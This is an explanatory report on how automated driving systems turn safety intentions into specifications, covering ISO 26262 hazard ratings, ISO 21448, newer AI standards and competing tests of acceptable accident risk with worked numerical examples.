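# How Self-Driving Vehicles Specify Harm and Trade Off Accident Risks

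## The gap between intended and specified behaviour

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate, brake and monitor traffic without a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this work an automated driving system (ADS). The best-known use is the driverless taxi, which companies run in a limited number of cities. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for such systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the regulations require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

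A computer cannot execute a plain-language statement of what people want from a self-driving vehicle, even a fair one. Engineers have to turn it into distances, speeds, probabilities and priorities, and the vehicle then avoids the harms that those quantities capture. These choices can also shift danger from one person to another. For instance, a car that brakes harder for pedestrians gives the driver behind less time to react.

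### Stages, levels and operating conditions

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides an ADS into four stages. Sensing components collect raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and sometimes from digital maps or roadside transmitters. Understanding components use the data to identify where the vehicle is, what objects are around it and where they are heading. Decision components use this information and a goal, such as a destination, to determine how to drive. Action components carry out the decision through the brakes, engine and steering.

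Errors in one stage carry over into later stages. If the understanding stage labels a pedestrian as a road sign, the decision stage plans a path past a road sign and doesn't apply its rules about pedestrians, however careful they are.

Products differ in how much of the driving they automate. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Most of the safety debate is about three of these levels.

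| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who takes over after a failure, or outside the system's operating conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, at the system's request, normally with at least several seconds' notice |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

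Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so when the trip cannot continue, it must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. This is now called a mitigated risk condition (SAE International used the older term, minimal risk condition). Depending on the fault, the vehicle may stop where it is or leave the traffic lane first.

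The operating conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, times of day and traffic for which engineers designed the system. A narrow ODD makes the engineers' job easier but limits what the vehicle can do. Burton and colleagues describe Level 3 systems that work only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather, without overtaking, and Level 4 systems that stay inside a mapped part of a city.

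Even a narrow ODD is hard to describe completely. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single intersection. For planning, one can list the lanes, lights, signs and road users. But a camera system also depends on the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and at the pixel level the combinations are practically infinite. An ODD is therefore always a coarse summary, and a literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), found no method for defining one completely. After an accident, it may therefore be unclear whether the system failed inside its ODD or had already left it.

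### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers mostly take their safety terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) sets out how those terms apply to automated vehicles. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this report, harm means physical injury to people unless otherwise noted. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk, which is a weaker condition than freedom from all risk.

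Nolte and colleagues use a collision with a pedestrian to show how these fit together. The hazard is latent whenever a vehicle shares the road with people. It becomes a hazardous event when the vehicle behaves incorrectly near a pedestrian, for example by failing to slow down. Injury follows if nobody manages to control the event. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the vehicle behaves incorrectly, how much of its time it spends near pedestrians, and how often nobody manages to control the resulting events.

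For example, suppose a vehicle fails to slow properly once every 10,000 hours, spends a fifth of its time near pedestrians, and one in ten failures near pedestrians ends in a collision. If the three factors are independent, the expected rate is 1/10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one collision per 500,000 hours. Halving any factor halves the rate, so a developer can get the same improvement from better software or from keeping the vehicle out of busy streets.

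Developers cannot realistically reduce the rate to zero, because they cannot foresee every situation on an open road. Nolte and colleagues point out that a vehicle cautious enough to compensate would sacrifice the mobility it was built to provide.

### The semantic gap and its causes

People know a good deal about how they want a car to behave but have written down very little of it. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between people's implicit, ambiguous intentions for a system and the explicit, concrete specification from which engineers build it. They trace the gap to three causes.

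One cause of the gap is that nobody can fully describe the driving environment. City streets hold people and vehicles of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and the mix changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues note, for example, that developers did not foresee electric scooters and that many image collections contain none, so a detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The system would then predict the rider's speed and path as if the rider were a pedestrian.

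Another cause is the complexity of the system. An urban ADS combines several kinds of sensor, since each has its own weaknesses, and passes the result through learned components that are hard to interpret. Burton and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to predict what the vehicle would decide in certain circumstances. It is difficult to write a complete specification for a system when its reactions can't be predicted.

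The remaining cause is the transfer of judgement from driver to machine. A traffic code can leave a lot out because human drivers interpret it, make allowances and recognise when a rule does not fit. Without a driver, someone has to build a substitute for that judgement into the system. *Safe AI* (2022) makes the stronger claim that nobody can specify human intuition or ethical judgement. This seems too strong for individual cases, because engineers can usually specify what the car should do in a situation they have anticipated. But they cannot specify the driver's ability to cope with situations that no one anticipated.

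### Turning "do not hit pedestrians" into an instruction

Almost nobody would dispute the instruction "do not hit pedestrians". A first attempt at a version that a machine can execute is a limit on distance. Let d(t) be the gap between the vehicle's body and the nearest pedestrian at time t, and require that

d(t) > 0 at every time t.

A car that passes a child at 50 km/h with two centimetres to spare satisfies the original instruction, which doesn't specify a minimum gap. The designers need to add one, and it has to vary with speed, since a metre may be ample at walking pace but reckless at 50 km/h. The right gap presumably also depends on the pedestrian, since a toddler needs more room than a police officer directing traffic.

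The formula also covers only the pedestrians that the sensors have found. Suppose a row of parked vans hides the pavement, and a person could step out 15 metres ahead. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction delay τ and braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

vτ + v²/(2a).

If the car brakes hard at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second, it needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and stops in time. From 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres, and would still be doing roughly 32 km/h when it reached the person. Most human drivers do not slow to 30 km/h beside every parked van, and a car that did would be very slow in many streets. Somebody has to decide how likely a hidden pedestrian must be before the car slows down, so choosing the speed setting means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

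Read literally, "do not hit pedestrians" requires an emergency stop for anything with the slightest chance of being a person, however close the following traffic, which hardly anyone intends. Burton and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with traffic law. Human drivers will sometimes cross a solid centre line to get round an obstacle, and an automated car that sticks to fixed rules where others expect flexibility may risk a rear-end collision. A usable specification needs some relative weighting of danger to the person in front and danger to the people behind, which "do not hit pedestrians" lacks.

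Finally, the car may hit someone anyway. d(t) is then zero, the vehicle has broken the constraint, and the formula does not rank its possible next moves. A human driver who felt a bump would stop and look. The closest standard term is the mitigated risk condition, but SAE International defines it in terms of the risk of a *crash*. Leaving the traffic lane before stopping often reduces that risk, but it is one of the worst things the vehicle could do if the injured person is under the car.

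### Why machine learning moves the problem

One response is to stop writing rules and let the system learn from examples. This helps with part of the problem, because a neural network can learn to recognise a pedestrian from labelled images even though nobody knows how to define one in terms of pixels.

Burton and colleagues argue that the difficulty then comes back in another place, an effect they compare to there being "no free lunch". Engineers no longer have to write the full specification, but they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. Their illustration is a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell apart from the first, the network gives the same object a 26% probability of being a human and 67% of being a road sign. (These figures illustrate a kind of behaviour;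 they are not measurements from a particular car.)

If the decision stage brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 50%, this change in the estimate makes the car start braking in one frame and stop braking in the next. Lowering the threshold to 20% makes it brake in both, but it will also brake for more real road signs, each time at some risk to the traffic behind. Averaging over several frames steadies the output but delays the decision, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. Real systems can cross-check several sensors, so a single bad frame need not determine whether the car brakes. Still, setting the threshold and the averaging period means deciding whom to protect from which risks, and training a system to recognise pedestrians does not determine either value.

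A learned function is also harder to check. A reviewer can compare a written rule with what people wanted, but has to judge a learned function mainly by its performance on a finite set of examples. Abrecht and colleagues stress that some gap always remains between the collected data and the actual ODD. Rare kinds of object are a particular concern, because a detector may be less accurate on objects that seldom appear in its training data. Labelling decisions, such as whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian, are also part of the specification.

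### Three different failures

If an automated vehicle injures a pedestrian, any of three things may have gone wrong, and each needs a very different remedy.

Sometimes people never settled what they intended the vehicle to do, such as how to balance the risk of hitting a pedestrian in front against the risk of a collision with a car behind. The software needs some number for this balance, so an engineer will have supplied one, but nobody can show that it is wrong if nobody agreed on what the right one would achieve. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) include competing objectives and differing views of tolerable risk among the sources of what they call specification uncertainty. More testing does not help here, because someone with the authority to choose the balance has to do so.

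*The specification missed the intent.* Nobody wants a car to drive off with a person underneath it. But if the specification only requires the car to leave the lane and stop after a collision, the car would do that while working exactly as designed. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this under specification insufficiencies. The remedy is to rewrite the requirement, but somebody must first notice the omission.

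*The system missed the specification.* The specification correctly requires the car to brake for pedestrians, but the network outputs 26% and the car does not brake. ISO 21448 treats a lack of technical capability as a performance insufficiency, while ISO 26262 covers broken electronic components. Better sensors, more training data or backup components may help.

Tests derived from the specification are good at catching a system that doesn't meet it, but almost useless for catching mistakes in the specification itself, because the tests contain the same mistakes. This is a reason to use "semantic gap" in Burton and colleagues' narrow sense, for the gap between intent and specification. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for the discrepancy between implied and *realised* functionality, which also includes systems that fail to meet a sound specification.

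The outcome alone rarely shows which failure occurred. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* cites automated vehicles in the United States that got stuck in fresh concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. A car that drives into fresh concrete may have no requirement about it, or it may have one but misclassify the concrete as ordinary road. An investigator would need the developer's requirements and the vehicle's recorded data to tell which happened.

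Burton and colleagues expect developers to keep amending specifications after deployment, as they learn how the vehicles behave in real traffic. Developers usually add a new function or operating mode for the case that went wrong. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, these dedicated solutions make the vehicles steadily more complex and less flexible in rare situations that nobody has yet handled. Complexity is also one cause of the gaps in the specification that these solutions are meant to close.

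## How safety standards classify harm and hazards

Before driverless taxis existed, the car industry already had a formal method for ranking hazards in ISO 26262, a standard first published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2011. The standard deals with functional safety, which concerns malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that ignores a command. According to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, the original subject was a single system such as braking or steering. An automated driving system (ADS) operates all of these systems and also replaces the driver who used to cope when one failed.

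### Rating a hazardous event

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets the requirements for the hazard analysis, which comes before detailed design. Engineers define the system and list the ways it could malfunction, describing each by what the vehicle would do. For brakes, the list would include no braking, weak braking, late braking and unintended braking. The engineers then pair each malfunction with driving situations, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead or heavy traffic behind. Each pair is a hazardous event, which they rate for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

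| Rating | Severity: injury to people | Exposure: how common the situation is | Controllability: who can still avoid the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low probability | More than 99% of people |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | Low, under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% of people |
| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium, 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% of people |
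| 4 | (no such class) | High, over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how common a driving situation is, not how often the system fails, because the analysis takes the malfunction as given. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, describes E1 as covering injuries that could happen only in rare operating conditions, and E4 as covering those that could happen in most operating conditions.

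An event can receive a severity rating even if it isn't certain to cause the injury. The standard's guidance uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6, and puts an event in S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury.

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (the least demanding) to D (the most). ISO 26262 prints a lookup table for this, but there is a shortcut. If any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL. Otherwise, add the three numbers:

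S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A.

Anything lower gets the label QM, for quality management, which means the developer's ordinary quality processes are enough. Of the 36 combinations of nonzero ratings, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A, and 18 give QM.

Engineers then write a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL, for example that the vehicle must not lose its braking when a pedestrian is ahead. A higher ASIL requires stricter reviews, more thorough tests and more reliable hardware to meet that goal. The ASIL applies only to the goal and the parts used to meet it, so calling a whole car "ASIL D" means very little. HORIBA MIRA complains that people too readily use the term without its context, and that some companies treat the standard as a set of boxes to tick.

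### Missed braking and needless braking

Suppose a fault in a driverless city taxi stops the braking command from reaching the brakes as a pedestrian crosses ahead. The collision could kill the pedestrian, so severity is S3. The taxi spends well over a tenth of its time near pedestrians, so exposure is E4. No driver can step in and the pedestrian has little time to react, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

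Now suppose a fault makes the same taxi brake hard needlessly with traffic close behind. A rear-end collision might injure someone severely, though probably not fatally (S2). Traffic behind is an everyday situation (E4). Most following drivers would manage to brake in time (C2). The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B.

These ratings are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose others. For example, S3 seems more accurate if a motorcyclist is following the vehicle, which would raise the rating for needless braking to ASIL C.

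The analysis ranks one accident above another before anyone writes the driving software. The developer will put more work into preventing missed braking than needless braking, so the pedestrian in front gets stronger protection than the driver behind. But the two ASILs do not set the braking threshold, which determines how many needless stops the developer accepts to avoid one missed pedestrian.

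The table implies a rough exchange rate between injuries. From E2 upwards, each step in exposure means the situation is about ten times as common, and each step in controllability means about ten times as many people fail to avoid the harm. A step in severity adds the same one point, so the table in effect treats an S3 injury as about ten times as bad as an S2 injury and a hundred times as bad as an S1 injury. For instance, an uncontrollable event that bruises people in everyday traffic scores 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, and an uncontrollable event that kills people in a situation taking up less than 1% of driving time scores 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so both get ASIL B. These ratios are inferred from the widths of the classes, which are too coarse for the ratios to be exact.

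The exposure rating also reduces protection for people in unusual places. If a vehicle drives only on motorways, where pedestrians are rare enough for E2, the rating for failing to brake for a pedestrian drops from D to B, although a stranded motorist walking along the carriageway would be hurt just as badly as a pedestrian in town.

An analyst can produce the same drop by describing the situation more narrowly. "Pedestrian ahead" is E4 in a city, while "pedestrian ahead on a wet bend at night" might be E2. ISO 26262 prohibits describing situations in so much detail that the ASIL is inappropriately lowered, but someone still has to judge when that has happened.

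### Controllability when nobody is driving

In a conventional car, controllability mostly refers to the driver's ability to avoid harm. The consultancy Kugler Maag notes that other people's reactions can count too, since a pedestrian might be able to jump out of the way. The rating is based on average drivers, so Kugler Maag adds that the analyst has to define what an average driver is. For automated vehicles, the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes controllability as the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation and avoid injury. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi usually can't do this in time.

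Removing the driver raises the rating for missed braking but not for needless braking. If the car has an attentive driver and a working brake pedal, and more than 99% of drivers would brake in time, the controllability of missed braking is C1. The sum is then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B, the same as needless braking. Without a driver, missed braking is ASIL D, two levels higher. Needless braking stays at B because the person who has to control it is the driver behind, who is still there.

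The human fallback in a Level 3 car needs several seconds' notice to take over, so they can't help if the brakes fail one second before a collision. For sudden failures like this, the analyst should probably rate the car as if nobody were driving.

Relying on other people's reactions may also be unfair. If the analyst assumes pedestrians can jump clear, the rating falls and the developer has to do less. But a toddler or someone in a wheelchair can't jump clear, so a rating based on average abilities leaves such people with more of the risk.

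### Harm from a system that works as built

Part 3 of ISO 26262 explicitly excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing has broken. This made sense for brakes, because what they should do is well understood and the danger is that they stop doing it. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to the later standard ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it.

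For an ADS, that assumption is the main thing in doubt. A network may mistake a pedestrian for a road sign even when the software is running as released and the hardware is working properly. The pedestrian is in as much danger as if the brakes had failed, but ISO 26262 doesn't cover the error because nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from what the standard calls functional insufficiencies. Some insufficiencies are gaps in the specification. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose specification of following distance is incomplete, so the car drives too close to the vehicle in front. Others are limits on performance, such as a sensor with too short a range or a computer that is too slow.

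Neither kind of insufficiency does any damage until something in the traffic situation activates it, which ISO calls the triggering condition. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, perhaps the angle of the sign on a bend. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in that circumstance, and the hazardous behaviour is the needless braking. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is behind and whether they can stop. A broken part could cause the same hazard, but replacing parts would not fix this one. Under ISO 21448, such an event isn't assigned an ASIL. Instead, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk may remain.

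The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. ISO calls misuse direct if it can trigger the hazardous behaviour, for example if someone switches on a highway system in a city and it fails to react to a stop sign. Misuse is indirect if it only makes the result worse or harder to control. For example, a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers does not cause the system's mistake, but will not correct it. If the car has a camera that monitors the driver, harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, something prevents the camera from detecting this, and something else makes the car steer wrongly at the same time. ISO also counts passengers unbuckling their seat belts in a driverless taxi as indirect misuse.

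The standard's vocabulary is a little misleading for anyone interested in the semantic gap, because ISO defines "intended functionality" as *specified* functionality, which makes intent and specification the same on paper. A gap between the two counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to handle misuse. The definition of a scenario can include "goals and values", and one of ISO's examples of a value is putting the safety of pedestrians ahead of avoiding monetary damage. The vocabulary includes no equivalent for the harder choice between the safety of a pedestrian in front and that of a driver behind.

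### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about a scenario and whether it is hazardous. The areas are shown here with invented examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Engineers have found that a sign on a certain type of bend makes the car brake |
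| Unknown | A carnival float blocks the road, which nobody considered, and the car stops anyway | Low sun on a wet road hides a cyclist beside a reflective lorry, and nobody has thought of it |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazardous scenarios, the standard lists measures such as changing the system, restricting its function, handing control to someone else or acting against misuse. With the road sign, engineers might train a better classifier or limit how hard the car brakes for stationary objects at highway speed. Handing control to a driver is an option at Level 2 but not at Level 4. If the measure works, the scenario moves into the known, non-hazardous area.

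Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by running simulations, injecting conditions that they suspect might cause trouble, and driving for long periods on test tracks and public roads. Once they find a scenario, it counts as known and they can try to fix it. They continue the search after release by monitoring vehicles in use.

*A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn et al., 2020) proposes systematically going through four combinations, based on whether the system is active or inactive and whether the vehicle is inside or outside its operational design domain (ODD). The paper applies this to a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams. If fog suddenly reduces visibility while the feature is active, the vehicle is outside its ODD even though nobody did anything wrong. The developer then has to show that the feature detects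 the change in time and either hands over to an alert driver or reaches a minimal risk condition. Birch and colleagues would also want evidence that ordinary changes in the weather don't keep forcing such handovers.

The diagram makes progress look steadier than it is, because a fix can create new hazards. Limiting braking for stationary objects prevents needless stops at road signs but also weakens the response to a stationary car. A scenario in the known, non-hazardous area may become hazardous after the change, so the team has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones.

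Burton and McDermid conclude that some triggering conditions will inevitably remain unknown in a system as complex as an ADS. Some conditions are obvious, such as lighting that affects a camera, but others involve complex interactions between the environment and the system's own state, which are difficult or impossible to predict. They therefore want engineers, as well as searching for triggering conditions, to build systems that can handle unforeseen events, and they criticise ISO 21448 for not addressing this. The criticism seems fair, although testing whether a car handles a listed scenario is much easier than showing that it would handle an unlisted one.

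ISO 21448 also gives no guidance on the numerical threshold for ending the search. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and leaves the developer to turn this into a criterion such as one accident per so many kilometres. Birch and colleagues note that standards for automated driving generally avoid saying how much remaining risk is reasonable. Developers and governments therefore generally set the numerical limits themselves.

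### Newer documents on AI and automated driving

ISO has since published two documents that fill in parts of this framework. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It models how errors arise in such components, explains how to derive their safety requirements, and gives guidance on data, testing and monitoring after release. In the pedestrian example, an engineer might start from the goal of not hitting pedestrians and derive a maximum rate of missed detections, then a requirement that the training images include people on electric scooters.

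Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. If the vehicle-level analysis missed a hazard, careful work on the network won't add it to the analysis. ISO also explains that it could not set detailed requirements because AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly. Developers have to build a safety argument for each project instead.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole ADS at Levels 3 and 4. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety through design, testing and activities after deployment, and discusses cybersecurity. It exempts any ADS that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, so it does not apply to the driverless taxis that companies were already running unless their developers choose to follow it.

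As of October 2026, all four documents are under revision. The third edition of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, on software, has reached the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, and HORIBA MIRA expected publication in late 2027. The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO listed *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* as a working draft in July 2026.

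ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as part of a planned series of full standards. ISO has also marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision, so developers of driverless vehicles are following guidance that may change within a few years.

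### Outcomes that the severity scale misses

ISO 26262 defines harm more narrowly than ISO/IEC Guide 51, counting only physical injury or damage to the health of people. It classifies an event that harms no one as S0 and requires no ASIL for it, no matter how often the event happens or how much people mind it.

Animals therefore count only through their effect on people. A deer on a country road matters because hitting it at 100 km/h could injure the passengers. A cat poses almost no danger to anyone in the car, so hitting it is S0, while braking hard to avoid it could cause an S2 collision with the car behind. Under this classification, braking for the cat adds risk and has no benefit. Many people would want the car to brake when the road behind is clear, but the developer would have to add that requirement for a reason other than preventing injury to people.

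Blocked ambulances are a less clear case. A patient who dies because a stopped car held up the ambulance has suffered damage to health, so the definition arguably includes the event. But the examples in the standard's severity guidance mostly describe collisions, and a team that works through collision types may never put the patient on the list. If it did, it might rate the event S3 for a possible death, E2 because emergency vehicles are nearby for less than 1% of driving time, and C2 because most ambulance crews would find a way round. The sum is 7, or ASIL A. If the team only considers the people in and around the stopped car, the event is S0 and disappears from the analysis. (ISO 26262 would apply only if a fault stopped the car. If the car stopped because it misunderstood the scene, the event would come under ISO 21448, and the developer would still have to recognise the delay as harm.)

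Traffic disruption is the hardest to identify, because stopping the vehicle is usually the remedy. ISO compares the minimal risk condition to the "safe state" in ISO 26262. A taxi that stops in its lane after losing its network connection may have met its safety goal. If 300 taxis lose the connection at once, they could block buses and fire engines from a city centre. An analysis that rates one vehicle in one situation is likely to miss this, because each stop is acceptable by itself.

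Developers can add these outcomes themselves. ISO 21448 allows qualitative acceptance criteria, so a company could limit how many of its vehicles may stop on the same street, or require that they never delay an ambulance by more than ten seconds. A city or an emergency service might well ask for such limits, but the standards' definition of harm doesn't prompt developers to include them.

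## How much risk is accepted, and for whom

ISO 21448 leaves developers and governments to decide how much risk may remain after engineers have dealt with known hazards. To decide, they need to compare the vehicle with something. For a driverless taxi, this could be the average driver, a good driver, the bus it replaces or a fixed limit on risk, and the taxi might pass one of these tests but fail another. Several of the tests add up harm across everyone on the road, so a taxi can pass them while making the road more dangerous for some people.

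### Six tests and what each permits

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare several of these tests and name absence of unreasonable risk as the prevailing one in the United States and the European Union. This test sets no numerical limit and permits any remaining risk that the decision-maker can defend as reasonable. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo turn the test into a review before each new deployment, in which the company evaluates the remaining risk against its own criteria. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same car without either misapplying the test.

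Positive risk balance is the requirement that automated driving cause less total harm than the human driving it replaces. It permits any distribution of harm as long as the total falls. Whether a system meets this requirement depends heavily on which human driving it is compared with. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Suppose the turnpike's rate is 1, the statewide average is 3, and an ADS that drives only on the turnpike has a rate of 2. The ADS then has a lower death rate than the statewide average but twice the rate of human drivers on the same road.

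In Britain the main test in safety regulation is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose an extra sensor costs £500 per car for 20,000 cars, or £10 million, and would prevent three deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £6 million. The cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the developer should probably fit the sensor. At £2,500 per car, the cost would be more than eight times the benefit and the developer could leave it out. The test can therefore permit a high risk that is very expensive to reduce, while prohibiting a low one that is cheap to reduce further.

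French railway engineers use another test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This resembles positive risk balance but can be much stricter, because it compares the new system with a particular service. A driverless minibus could easily be safer than private cars but more dangerous than the bus and professional driver it replaces. Because the test considers only overall safety, it still permits greater risk for some passengers or pedestrians if the reduction in risk for others is larger.

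A cap on individual risk protects the person most exposed. One version from European railway engineering starts with the death rate of the age group least likely to die, roughly 2 in 10,000 per year, and lets a technical system add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per year. But such a cap does little to limit total deaths. If 50 million people each faced the maximum risk, the system could kill 500 people a year and still meet the cap.

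The last test compares the ADS with a careful and competent human driver. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers. The test permits crashes that a good driver could not have avoided. If regulators apply it to behaviour as well as crash rates, it also rules out mistakes that no good driver would make, even in a car that rarely crashes.

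### When total deaths fall but pedestrians lose

Suppose crashes kill 100 people a year in a region, and the number falls to 70 after automated vehicles replace human drivers.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

This system meets the standard of positive risk balance because it prevents 30 deaths a year, but it violates a ban on risk transfer because ten more pedestrians die. Many of those pedestrians would never have ridden in the vehicles, so they bear a new risk and receive little of the benefit.

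These totals aren't enough to apply most of the other tests. The "as low as reasonably practicable" test depends on whether the developer could have prevented the extra pedestrian deaths at a sensible cost. The careful and competent driver test depends on how the 30 pedestrians died. A cap on individual risk depends on how concentrated the danger is. If the risk is spread evenly over ten million people, each has a 3 in a million chance of dying as a pedestrian, well below the railway cap. If all the deaths occur among 100,000 people who walk along a few busy routes, the chance is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the cap.

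One might try to settle the matter by giving pedestrian deaths extra weight. If a pedestrian's death counts w times as much as an occupant's, total harm changes from 80 + 20w to 40 + 30w. The system reduces weighted harm as long as

40 + 30w < 80 + 20w, or w < 4.

Anyone who rejects the system on weighted totals has to count one pedestrian's death as worse than four occupants' deaths, and few people would defend that ratio. The case against the system has to rest on another objection, probably that it is unfair to impose a new danger on some people to protect others.

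The disagreement becomes sharper if a second design is available. Suppose the vehicles could drive more cautiously near pedestrians, causing more rear-end collisions, so that 55 occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year. This design satisfies both positive risk balance and the ban on risk transfer, but total deaths are 75 instead of 70, so the ban results in five more deaths a year.

A ban on risk transfer is also hard to apply. Pedestrian deaths can rise even as the risk per kilometre walked falls, because people may walk more once traffic seems safer. If the distance walked doubles while deaths rise from 20 to 30, the risk per kilometre has fallen by a quarter. Someone must also choose which groups to compare. Pedestrians as a whole might become safer while blind pedestrians become less safe, so the groups should not be too broad. But if a regulator checks 20 independent groups, each with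 a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to face more risk when none does.

### Whether one test is enough

Koopman and Widen argue that positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient for a vehicle to be acceptably safe. They say developers should also limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators about specific features and address concerns about ethics and fairness.

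Their argument is partly practical. They put the death rate at about one per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A company launching a new service has driven far too few miles to show that its vehicles have a lower rate. Even later, each software update raises doubts about whether earlier miles still count as evidence. A faulty update could also cause many severe crashes at once, which forecasts that treat accidents as independent would miss. A company that appeals to a net saving of lives is therefore usually relying on a prediction.

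Koopman and Widen also argue that an overall improvement in safety can conceal a harmful feature. Suppose ordinary cars without automatic emergency braking injure 100 people over some distance. Over the same distance, a new car with emergency braking injures 70 when a person drives it and 90 when the automation does. The company can claim a positive risk balance because the automated car is safer than the ordinary fleet, but switching on the automation injures 20 more people than leaving it off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of an automation feature had an estimated 11% higher crash rate with it on than off, though their cars still had a much lower crash rate than the average US vehicle.

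Some of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases concern how people die. In one, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone this way could not defend the act by pointing to lives saved on other days. Koopman and Widen think the same should hold for a computer driver, and that the manufacturer should be responsible.

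Koopman and Widen want developers to look beyond legal fault, and would require improvements both in crashes that are the automated vehicle's fault and in all crashes it is involved in. A taxi fleet that brakes unpredictably, for example, might have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, with the driver behind at fault every time. Counting all crashes covers the needless braking from the hazard analysis.

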